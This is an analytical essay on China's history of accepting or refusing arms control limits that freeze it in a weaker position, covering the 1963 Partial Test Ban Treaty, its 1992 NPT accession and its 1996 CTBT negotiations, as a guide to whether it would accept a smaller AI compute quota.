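# China's arms control record and whether it would accept a smaller AI compute quota

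## What it means to freeze a state in a weaker position

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, test or deploy. For most of its history, nuclear arms control has been between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), whose arsenals were close enough in size that the same ceiling constrained both about equally. China has held far fewer warheads than either since its first nuclear test in 1964, so a limit that is even-handed between the other two can affect it very differently. Other governments have still pressed China several times to accept such limits. It refused some of them, and it signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. It supports in principle a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT), which would stop states from making more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for warheads,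 but negotiations on that treaty remain blocked.

China's arms control record has lately become relevant to AI. Developers train and run advanced AI systems using compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips. A treaty could restrain AI by setting a compute quota, a limit on how much compute each state may hold or use. China has less compute than the United States, a shortfall that the former US official Chris McGuire discussed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so a treaty that divided compute roughly as states hold it now would give China the smaller share. If China has resisted nuclear limits that fix it below its rivals, would it also resist a smaller compute quota?

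China's record on agreements that would freeze it in a weaker position is mixed. Chinese leaders believe that American calls for arms control aim to constrain China's military modernisation, according to Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*. The Chinese arms control scholar Wu (2019) wrote that the purpose of such agreements is not "to solidify anyone's global dominance". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* lists China's refusal to consider reductions before the United States and Russia make them as one of its standing positions. But it also lists support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT), both of which would constrain a latecomer more than the states that tested weapons and produced fissile material first.

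### A gap that an agreement holds open

Frozen inferiority is a position in which an agreement stops a weaker state from closing its gap with a stronger one. Suppose state A has 100 missiles and has stopped building, while state B has 20 and adds 10 a year, so B would catch up in eight years. If they sign a treaty today that bans both from adding missiles, A will still have 100 and B will still have 20 eight years later. Both gave up the right to build, but only B was using it, so B ends up with 80 fewer missiles than it would otherwise have had.

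B was already weaker before the treaty, and the treaty made that weakness last. How much B lost depends on what it would have done without the treaty. If B had not been building, it would have given up almost nothing and might even have benefited, since A could no longer pull further ahead. In *Toward Trilateral Arms Control* (2021), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Kroenig and Massa allow that Beijing might accept unfavourable terms if it expected to lose an arms race with the United States. A weaker state that thinks it is catching up does not have that reason to accept.

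Limits can produce this result in different ways, and the differences matter for how a government receives them.

A halt at present levels turns whatever each state has today into its ceiling. That is the treaty A and B signed above.

A formally equal rule is a limit worded the same for every party, even if it restricts some more than others. Say A and B agree to stop making the metal used in warheads. A has enough stored metal for 60 more missiles, and B has enough for 20. B can keep building for two years, until it reaches 40 missiles, while A could reach 160. The text does not distinguish between a stronger and a weaker party. A halt is also worded equally, but it fixes the totals, whereas a ban on production or testing leaves the totals alone and removes one way to increase them.

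An unequal quota gives named parties different amounts: 100 missiles for A, say, and 30 for B.

B would have 30 missiles under this quota and 20 under the halt. It may still prefer the halt, because the quota would require it to sign a treaty that states its lower rank. Kroenig and Massa make a similar comparison for warheads. They judged that China would almost certainly refuse a treaty that wrote down the existing imbalance, partly because it was enlarging its arsenal and partly because of its memory of the "unequal treaties" that Western powers imposed on it in the century before 1949. They wrote that a freeze would have the same practical effect but might be less of a slight, since every party would accept the same obligation. This is a forecast by American analysts, and no government has tested it by offering China both drafts.

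Equal wording does not always freeze anyone, either. If A and B agreed on a ceiling of 100 missiles each, B could build for eight years and reach parity while complying with the treaty. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026, would have worked like this for China. When the first Trump administration proposed bringing China into it, Wu agreed with Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the idea opened the door to deep American cuts or large Chinese increases. On the American side, Kroenig and Massa worried that an equal treaty might legitimise a Chinese build-up.

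### How far behind China is

The usual source for warhead numbers is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, estimates the arsenals as of January. The ratios in the last two columns are calculated from these estimates.

| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China | US warheads per Chinese warhead | Russian warheads per Chinese warhead |
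|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total inventory, including retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Military stockpile (usable warheads) | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 | 52 | 53 |

Press reports tend to use the top row, and Feng rounds it generously in describing a Chinese stockpile "nearly 10 times smaller" than the other two. The middle row is a better measure of military strength, because the top row includes 1,342 retired American warheads and 1,020 Russian ones awaiting dismantlement, while China has few, if any. The bottom row reflects China's practice of keeping most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. All the numbers are estimates, and Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to the figure of 34. The estimates have become harder to check since New START expired, because the official declarations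 of American and Russian deployments ended with the treaty.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, so a halt on those launchers at present levels would freeze China in front. China is behind in warheads, and a negotiator who wanted to hold it in second or third place would have to choose carefully what to count.

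Since 2019, the ratios of American and Russian warheads to Chinese ones have fallen by more than half, but the absolute gaps have narrowed much less. Wu gave stockpiles in 2019 of about 290 warheads for China, 3,800 for the United States and 4,350 for Russia. The United States had 13 warheads for each Chinese one and Russia had 15, compared with 6 and 7 now. The absolute gap with the United States fell by only 12 per cent, from 3,510 warheads to 3,080, and the gap with Russia fell by about 7 per cent.

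China is a long way from parity on any of these trends. It added about 20 warheads in 2025, and at that pace it would need a century and a half to reach today's American stockpile. The US Defense Department expects a much quicker rise, to more than 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. Even then, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China would have about a quarter of either rival's present stockpile. A halt today would therefore stop China from building roughly 380 warheads that it may be planning to add over the next few years. The totals alone cannot show whether Beijing sees those warheads as a small sacrifice or as the difference between a vulnerable deterrent and a secure one.

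### Signing, ratifying and pausing

How much a limit would disadvantage a state is separate from how firmly the state has accepted it. Governments can accept a limit in several ways that do not fully bind them.

Signing most arms control treaties does not yet bind a state to every provision. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. To be fully bound, the state must also ratify the treaty, which requires domestic approval. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, makes that decision. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The treaty must also enter into force, which usually requires a certain number of other states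 to ratify it. The CTBT has not yet entered into force.

A moratorium is a declared halt that a state can end without breaking a treaty. It can stop the same activity as a treaty, even for decades, but it is easier to end. A government leaving a treaty has to give notice and usually reasons, while one ending a moratorium only has to announce it, or perhaps not even that if the programme is secretive.

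China uses several arms control instruments side by side. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, sets out the government's current policy. On the test ban, the government bases its case on having signed the treaty in September 1996 and on a testing moratorium that it says it has always honoured. On the size of arsenals, it wants the countries with the largest ones to make "drastic and substantive reductions" before anyone else, with the other nuclear-weapon states joining negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government also says that China "has ratified or signed" over 20 multilateral arms control treaties. The figure may well be right, but it counts treaties China has ratified together with those it has only signed, which is a much weaker commitment.

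A political statement is weaker than all of these because it is not legally binding. The latest item in China's arms control record is a statement of this kind, made on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control with them. Omitting the condition from one speech falls well short of dropping it, but it is more movement than Beijing had shown for some time.

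### Four questions to put to each case

China's responses have varied enough that a bare count of acceptances and refusals would mislead. Four questions make the cases comparable.

Arms control limits freeze different things, and a government might tolerate one kind of limit and not another. A cap on warheads fixes their number. A test ban mostly fixes what a state's weapon designers know, since a country that has run few tests has less data to work from. A production ban fixes the stock of fissile material but leaves the state free to turn what it has into warheads. A compute quota would limit an input to a great many civilian and military activities. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison between AI and arms control on this ground, calling it a category error to treat a general-purpose capability as a class of weapons that can be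 counted and capped (NIPP 2026). If that is right, a compute quota would freeze much more than a warhead limit ever did, and China's nuclear record would, if anything, understate its resistance to one.

If the missile example is a guide, a halt hurts a state that is closing the gap and has little effect on one that is standing still, so one would expect China to resist most when its programme was moving fastest. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a book chapter on Chinese strategy, argues instead that past progress did not come from China matching the United States in some military capability. On this account, the two countries start from different assumptions about deterrence. China has put more value on broad declarations, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, and the United States on specific numerical limits with detailed verification. If so, the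 form of a limit may matter more than its timing, and China would be less likely to accept a compute quota, since a numerical limit with inspections is the kind the United States prefers.

China might object to ending up behind, or to signing an agreement that explicitly puts it behind. Only limits with equal wording but unequal effects can help show which, and the bans on testing and fissile material production are limits of this kind. If China accepted such bans while it was well behind, the wording matters to some degree. If it accepted them only once they required it to give up little, the wording may have been just a convenience.

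The most useful evidence is what China did and what it gave up, because saying that a government "supports" arms control can mean that it closed its test site or that it voted for a resolution. Stopping an activity that the armed forces still want is stronger evidence of willingness than backing a treaty that nobody is about to conclude. Refusals can also be misleading, because a government can walk away from talks for reasons unrelated to being frozen in second place. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

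## The 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China had no nuclear weapon when it first faced a limit that would have frozen it in a weaker position. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August and opened to all other states. Article I, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963), barred the parties from carrying out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions stayed legal if the radioactive debris did not leave the territory of the state that tested, according to the reference page *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

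The three founders had each been testing nuclear weapons for more than a decade. China had not yet tested one but was close to doing so. Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a digest hostile to Beijing, reported a Chinese forecast of nuclear weapons "in the not too distant future". It also quoted the American negotiator Averell Harriman as saying that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought China would need "a long, long time" to build a nuclear capacity of any importance. China exploded its first bomb less than fifteen months after Harriman's remark.

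### Why Beijing refused

The Chinese government published its response on 31 July, before the signing. Taiwan Review quoted passages that called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and accused the three powers of "attempting to consolidate their nuclear monopoly". The magazine had an incentive to choose the harshest lines, but Beijing repeated both charges in nearly the same words in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of its first nuclear test.

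In September 1963, Premier Zhou Enlai told a Kenyan delegation that the nuclear powers were giving up atmospheric tests because they had already got the essential data from them, while keeping everything they still needed, including underground tests, production and stockpiling (*Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1963). He made the same case a year later to Douglas Jay, a British minister, claiming that the United States had carried out almost 400 atmospheric tests before it lost interest in them (*Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister President*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964). The usual count is much lower, a little over 200, but it supports his point just as well. The treaty's rule was formally equal, but it banned a kind of test that the United States had largely finished with and China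 was about to start.

Chinese officials also objected to how the three powers had made the treaty. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations in 1963 and talked through their ambassadors in Warsaw. At a meeting there on 7 August, the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, asked how a few nuclear powers could decide human destiny by themselves, and said that nobody could settle a major international question without China, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). Its editors' notes also mention a press conference on 1 August at which President Kennedy warned that a nuclear-armed China might create the most dangerous situation since the Second World War. Chinese leaders therefore had reason to believe that the Americans wanted to stop their bomb. A few days later the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Pakistan's ambassador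 in private that China could not sign because the treaty "is targeted against us", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963).

The three powers could have dealt with China's complaint about exclusion by inviting it to Moscow, but they could not have dealt with its complaint about data without letting it test. The complaint about data was probably the obstacle, since an invitation would hardly have changed China's insistence on its right to make atomic weapons. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, by the Indian foreign ministry official Sinha (1964), describes memoranda in which China warned Moscow, while the treaty was still under discussion, that it would not tolerate any American–Soviet treaty "aimed at depriving the Chinese people of their right to make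 atomic weapons".

Beijing made a counter-offer that, on paper, went much further than the treaty. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposed a world conference to abolish all nuclear weapons. The first steps were to be the removal of foreign bases, nuclear-free zones, a ban on nuclear exports and an end to all tests, including underground ones. Ending all tests would have stopped China's programme a year before its first explosion. One of the proposed zones covered China, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. Sinha thought the offer was tactical, a popular justification for building the bomb once the others had predictably refused. He was not a neutral reader, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962, but the offer does look very safe, because China would have had to give up its bomb only if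 both superpowers gave up theirs.

China had also backed a test halt earlier, at another convenient time. In December 1957 it endorsed a Soviet proposal to stop nuclear tests (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Announcement from the Chinese Government Supporting the Soviet Union's Suggestion for Peace*, 1957). Two months earlier, Moscow had secretly agreed to help China build its own nuclear weapon. By China's account, the Soviet government tore up that agreement in June 1959, and after that Beijing saw a Soviet signature on a test ban as part of the same betrayal.

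### What signing would have cost

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, on top of a steel tower in the Xinjiang desert. The 1963 test ban would have prohibited this test if China had joined it.

If China had signed the 1963 treaty, it could still have tested underground. Zhou exaggerated when he told the Kenyans that countries which signed had no right to possess nuclear weapons, since the treaty did not mention possession. But an underground test requires a state to dig a shaft or tunnel, contain the explosion and measure it from inside the rock, all of which is hard for a country testing its first device. China did not manage one until 1969. In June 1967 it had dropped a hydrogen bomb of about three megatons from an aircraft, and it would have struggled to contain an explosion of that size underground. Signing would therefore have delayed China's first test by some years,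 probably five at most, because it might have learned to test underground sooner if it had no alternative. The wait for large warheads could perhaps have been much longer.

The 1963 test ban would have left China free to build as many bombs as it liked, but unable to test their designs properly, which would have capped what its designers could learn. It came when the Chinese programme was advancing as fast as it ever had, which is when a weaker state has most to lose. China opposed the treaty even though its terms were equal. This suggests that equal terms are not enough to win China's consent when the burden falls mainly on China and the project at stake is one its leaders regard as vital.

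Status was another motive. Sinha quotes Chen Yi telling Japanese journalists in October 1963 that China wanted nuclear weapons partly because "they are a mark of a first-class power". The government's statement on the day of the test has a similar tone: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." In the same statement, the government promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

Refusing to sign the test ban required no concessions from Beijing, but it left China more isolated. An American assessment in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* predicted that Khrushchev would get as many countries as he could to sign so that China would be isolated. More than 100 governments did sign. An American memorandum from August 1963, held by the National Security Archive, noted that the Soviet government was arguing publicly against a Chinese bomb for the first time. Still, China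 had less to lose from isolation than most states, because it already had no seat at the United Nations and hardly any relations with Western governments, and was under an American trade embargo.

China never signed the treaty, but it held its last atmospheric test in 1980, and *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists it among the states that now abide by the ban. By 1980 China had the data and could test underground. Zhou had accused the Americans of stopping at roughly the same point.

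### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, classes members that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and all others as non-nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), they must also conclude agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals but promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

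Only five states had tested a nuclear weapon before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Refusing the 1963 ban allowed China to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, with a little over two years to spare. If it had signed the ban and waited until it could test underground, it would have missed the cut-off, unless the negotiators had then chosen a different date.

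China refused to join the NPT for more than twenty years, even though the treaty gave it a higher status than nearly every other country. According to *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022), China presented itself during the Cold War as standing with the Third World against an American and Soviet nuclear monopoly, and criticised the treaty on those grounds. Sha Zukang, who later led China's arms control diplomacy, gave a blunter explanation in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). Other governments had negotiated the treaty before the People's Republic entered the United Nations, he said, so "Why should we join?" He added that many people thought the treaty discriminatory, and that it included no promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

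### Why China joined in 1992

France, the other nuclear power outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced on 3 June 1991 that it would sign. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) noted that this left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council still refusing. Reginald Bartholomew, an American under-secretary of state, went to Beijing that month to urge China to join. On 10 August Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to accede. The legislature approved the decision at the end of December, and China joined on 9 March 1992.

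Self-interest does not easily explain when China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's unequal terms had favoured China since 1968 and did not change afterwards, so Beijing could have accepted its privileged status at the start.

A better version of this explanation is that China came to value the privilege of being a recognized nuclear-weapon state more. In 1963 Zhou complained to the Kenyans that a test ban would deny peace-loving countries the right to nuclear weapons. The NPT permanently denies that right to Kenya and almost every other country, but China joined it anyway. In the 1990s Sha said that the spread of nuclear weapons was in nobody's interest, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's".

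The other explanation is that China wanted to restore its reputation abroad. After the army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Western governments kept their distance, and Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrialised democracy to visit since. Li announced the decision during that visit, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China would attach no conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. According to the Japanese minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991), Li asked only that Japan urge other nuclear powers to renounce first use, and said that even this was not a condition. China would have asked for more if it had been bargaining over its security.

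The events of 1989 cannot fully explain the change, though. Sha traced it to Deng Xiaoping's opening of the country, which began a decade earlier, and to a run of American–Soviet agreements that made the trend towards disarmament "very clear". Li told Kaifu that China was already following the treaty in practice. France had the same privileged status and had refused the treaty for just as long, and it joined five months after China although it had no massacre to live down. The end of the Cold War probably influenced both governments, and isolation made joining more urgent for China.

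The diplomatic explanation accounts better for the timing, while China's status as a recognized nuclear state explains why joining required little sacrifice. India, which first tested in 1974, would have had to join as a non-nuclear state and give up the bomb, and it has never joined. China kept all of its weapons and went on testing them until 1996, but it did give up some freedom to export nuclear technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) reported that Western countries were particularly worried about Chinese nuclear assistance to the Third World, and the treaty put legal limits on such help.

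The NPT is easy to misread as a precedent for a smaller compute quota. It froze the list of states that may legally have nuclear weapons, but China was already on that list, and the treaty neither capped its arsenal nor slowed its programme. The text gives members unequal standing, and China joined after years of objecting to this on principle. That shows Beijing can accept an openly unequal treaty when it holds the higher rank. A quota that explicitly gave China less than the United States would put it in the lower rank, which India refused to accept.

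China still objected to the treaty on principle after joining it. The treaty's first term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. In September 1992 a Chinese official, visibly irritated by Russian pressure on the issue, replied that an indefinite extension would prolong discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear states, according to a US State Department record. He wanted the nuclear powers to move first. Sha recalled that on the eve of the 1995 conference his government decided to support only another 25 years, and that he persuaded it to change its position while he was in New York. He argued that a fixed term would tell other states when they could start building bombs. He also said that more than half the members, many of them poor countries on good terms with Beijing, had already sponsored the indefinite extension, and he thought it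 would be "politically wrong" to oppose them. Sha gave this account 21 years later, credited himself with the change, and misdated the accession. But if he remembered the argument correctly, his government changed its mind largely because it did not want to stand alone against the developing countries it claimed to speak for.

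## Signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996

China kept testing nuclear weapons after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, while the other nuclear powers were stopping. Moscow had halted its tests in 1990, Britain held its last in 1991, and France paused in 1992. The United States held its last test in September 1992, and Congress barred it from testing after September 1996 unless another country did so. Governments then negotiated a permanent ban, the CTBT. China signed it on 24 September 1996, although it had tested far less than the United States or Russia and was in the middle of developing a new generation of warheads. This is the clearest evidence that China will accept a limit that keeps it behind.

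### Why a test ban favours the states that have tested most

China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, according to *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia 1997), a study for the US Congress. A newer Chinese total is 46. The study counts 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France and 45 by Britain. The United States had therefore run about 23 tests for each Chinese one. Britain's total matches China's, but the comparison is misleading because the British ran 24 of their tests jointly with the Americans in Nevada.

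Designers need a lot of test data to develop modern warheads. In the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, ordinary explosive squeezes a shell of plutonium or uranium until it fissions, and a little hydrogen gas inside the shell fuses and boosts the blast. Radiation from that explosion then compresses and ignites a second stage, which supplies most of the energy. Shrinking the first stage leaves less margin for error, and designers can hardly trust a new one until they have exploded it. Designers still want smaller first stages because a lighter warhead lets a missile fly further or carry several warheads, and makes missiles easier to fit on trucks and submarines.

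A state that had run a thousand tests could therefore stop testing and still have a full set of light, proven designs. It could also keep using its test records. The American physicist Richard Garwin pointed out in 1993 that young designers could model old explosions on a computer and check their calculations against the test results. Designers at American laboratories had about 90 weapon types to practise on.

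A latecomer that stopped testing on the same day as other countries would have only what its designers had learned by then, as China would have under the 1963 treaty.

### The objection of 1993

In June 1993 Chinese weapons scientists made this complaint to six visiting American experts at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which does theoretical work for China's bomb programme. The Americans' record of the meeting, the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, reports in its opening summary the Chinese view that a ban under existing conditions "will only freeze this situation".

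The speaker was Chen Xueyin, a senior scientist at the Ninth Academy, China's counterpart to the Los Alamos laboratory. He presented a paper, almost certainly on Thursday 3 June, the second day of discussions. In the detailed notes, he says that a ban "can only freeze situation", so the smoother wording is the American editor's.

By "situation" Chen meant the size of the arsenals. He had asked whether a ban would lead to disarmament, and answered that in 2003 the American and Russian arsenals would still be about ten times the size of the British, French and Chinese ones. A test ban does not freeze the size of arsenals, but Chen objected that China would give something up while the gap remained. He came closer to saying that a ban would lock in China's inferiority when he said that no state should use one to limit others and "preserve one's own superiority".

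His colleagues looked for a version of the rule that would restrict China less. Liu Gongliang suggested letting each nuclear power run one or two tests a year as a step towards a ban. Another Chinese participant asked whether a quota of perhaps 20 tests would be fairer than a three-year deadline. China had been testing about once a year and the United States about 20 times, so an equal quota would have severely restricted the United States but barely affected China. The scientists did not object to such numerical limits.

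Du Shuhua thought that China could consider stopping its tests by a fixed date if every nuclear power promised not to use nuclear weapons first. When asked, Chen said September 1996 would be possible on those terms. At lunch he explained that his colleagues were working on insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, and needed "only a few" more tests. The Americans got the impression that the Chinese were not sure they would finish by 1996.

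These were private remarks, recorded through an interpreter, by people whose careers depended on testing, and they did not commit the government. They were close to its opening position but much less so to what it eventually signed.

### Testing against a deadline

In June 1993, the Chinese scientists put their country's total at 38 tests. The final total was 45, so China ran seven more in the next three years, roughly double its earlier pace. The United States, Russia and Britain ran none in that time, while France resumed testing for one last series in 1995 and early 1996.

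American intelligence agencies thought the approaching ban was driving China's testing schedule. Declassified documents in Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (2006) include a February 1993 report that China planned to speed up its testing because of pressure for a ban in 1996. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency titled a joint paper of September 1994 "Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban". Outside experts agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). China still tested slowly by other countries' standards, and Medalia noted that even these years were well within its historical rate. The pace looks fast partly because China tested so little in the 1980s. It stopped testing for 30 months from 1985, according to NDU Press (2015).

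China scheduled its nuclear tests around its diplomacy. On 5 October 1993 it promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996" and tested a device the same day. It tested again on 15 May 1995, less than three days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend that treaty indefinitely. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) lists its last two tests on 8 June and 29 July 1996. Negotiators in Geneva began their final session on 29 July, and China's testing moratorium took effect the next day.

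China also helped to delay the treaty while it raced to finish its nuclear tests. Many non-nuclear states wanted a treaty by spring 1995. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), by Acronym, a British disarmament group that followed the talks closely, attributes the failure to finish by then largely to France and China, and says China delayed because it wanted to continue testing.

### What China asked for in Geneva

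Negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which then had 38 members and made decisions by consensus. They were the first major multilateral disarmament negotiations that China took part in from start to finish, according to Zou (1999), a senior colonel in the Chinese army who was a negotiator and technical expert on the delegation.

All five nuclear powers tried to protect their own programmes. Britain and France wanted exemptions for safety tests, and the United States wanted to be able to withdraw easily after ten years. China had more demands, and the negotiators dealt with them one by one.

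The United States at first wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT or less, which help to check that a warhead will not go off by accident. The allowance would have applied to every country, but only the United States had the equipment to learn much from such small explosions. Britain wanted a limit of 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia at least 10 tons, and France 100 to 300 tons. China officially demanded a ban on any test that released nuclear energy, but other delegations understood that it would prefer a limit of several hundred tons if there had to be one. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) explains China's official demand as mainly a way to block the low American limit, which Beijing thought would benefit only the United States.

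In August 1995 France and then the United States accepted a ban with no threshold, as China had publicly asked. An outcry over French testing in the Pacific had much to do with this, and so did an American scientific panel's finding that small tests added little to safety. China's refusal of the 1.8-kilogram limit also mattered, because it left the nuclear powers to choose between zero and a much higher limit that the rest of the world would have rejected.

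China wanted the treaty to exempt nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as mining or large-scale construction. The United States had tried such explosions and given up on them in 1977, and the Soviet Union had carried out more than a hundred. China had never carried out any, and argued that this was a reason to keep the option open, since it was a populous developing country short of energy and minerals. Other governments replied that nobody could verify that weapons designers learned nothing from such an explosion.

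Negotiators disagreed about why China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. At first most assumed that the demand was a bargaining chip. When China did not trade it away, some began to fear that it was stalling until the American elections of November 1996, hoping that a Republican president would reject the treaty and take the blame. By spring 1996 China was alone in making the demand, and in June it gave way. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but a review conference ten years after it takes effect may consider allowing peaceful ones if no member objects. This provision saved China some face, and China gave up little by conceding because it had no peaceful nuclear explosion programme.

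China asked for articles in which the nuclear powers would promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against states without any. The other four nuclear powers opposed this, and many non-nuclear governments that liked the idea thought it belonged in another treaty. In September 1995, China backed away from a separate demand that the preamble commit states to the early destruction of all nuclear arms. In March 1996, the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, moved the no-first-use articles to the back of his draft, along with the one on peaceful explosions, to hint that China should drop them, and the final treaty left them out. Chen and Du had both called such a promise more important than a test ban, so China signed without the one thing its scientists had said they wanted in return.

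**Evidence and inspections.** The treaty sets up a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions and radioactive gas, and it allows inspectors to visit suspicious sites. China did not want states to request inspections based on their own satellites and intelligence, known as national technical means. Few countries had such means, and the Chinese expected the United States and Russia to use them selectively, according to the Indian think tank Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026). China proposed that the treaty organisation have its own satellites.

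China failed to exclude evidence that states gather themselves, but it used that dispute to win a higher voting threshold for inspections. Under the draft of June 1996, a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes, could order an inspection. China wanted two thirds, or 34 votes, because it feared that the United States and its allies could muster 26 regardless of the evidence. Ramaker had declared the negotiations over, and Washington was telling other countries not to reopen the text. But China's signature depended on a higher threshold, and the United States gave in. The final text requires at least 30 votes and allows states to submit evidence from their own satellites. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes India's fury that the text could change for China when nobody would discuss India's proposals.

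China, Britain and Russia insisted that the treaty should not enter into force until every state able to test had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Zou says this was one of two points on which her delegation refused to compromise, along with abuse of inspections. The demand makes sense for China, which would otherwise have given up testing while India, with which it had fought a war, remained free to test. The negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after 44 listed states had ratified it.

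India had been the first country to call for a halt to nuclear testing, in 1954 (Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*). Now it refused to be on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and it blocked the treaty in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and China and the other four nuclear powers were among the 71 states that signed on the first day.

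### What China had mastered by then

Signing the treaty would have been a great sacrifice if China had still had only the heavy bombs of the 1960s. The size of the actual sacrifice depends on what China's designers learned from their last tests, and assessments of it have changed as evidence has come out.

The evidence available in the 1990s was indirect. Medalia noted that all the tests certain to have reached a megaton took place by 1976, and that most of the smaller ones from 1972 to 1992 had yields of ten kilotons or less, but that yields rose well above 20 kilotons in 1993–96. China had often used horizontal tunnels, which suit elaborate experiments on how radiation affects equipment, but seven of the nine 1990s tests he could locate were in vertical shafts, which suit warhead development. Medalia concluded that China was designing lighter weapons for new missiles, but he did not know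 whether it had succeeded.

Hui Zhang, a nuclear physicist who trained in Beijing and works at Harvard, has since given a much fuller account in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), which goes through the Chinese tests one by one using Chinese-language sources that earlier historians had not analysed. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, extracts the main figures. One warhead, the "535", which China tested in 1992, weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons. China developed another through its tests of 1992 to 1996, which Zhang calls the "5×5" because he does not know its real name. It weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons, more than six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

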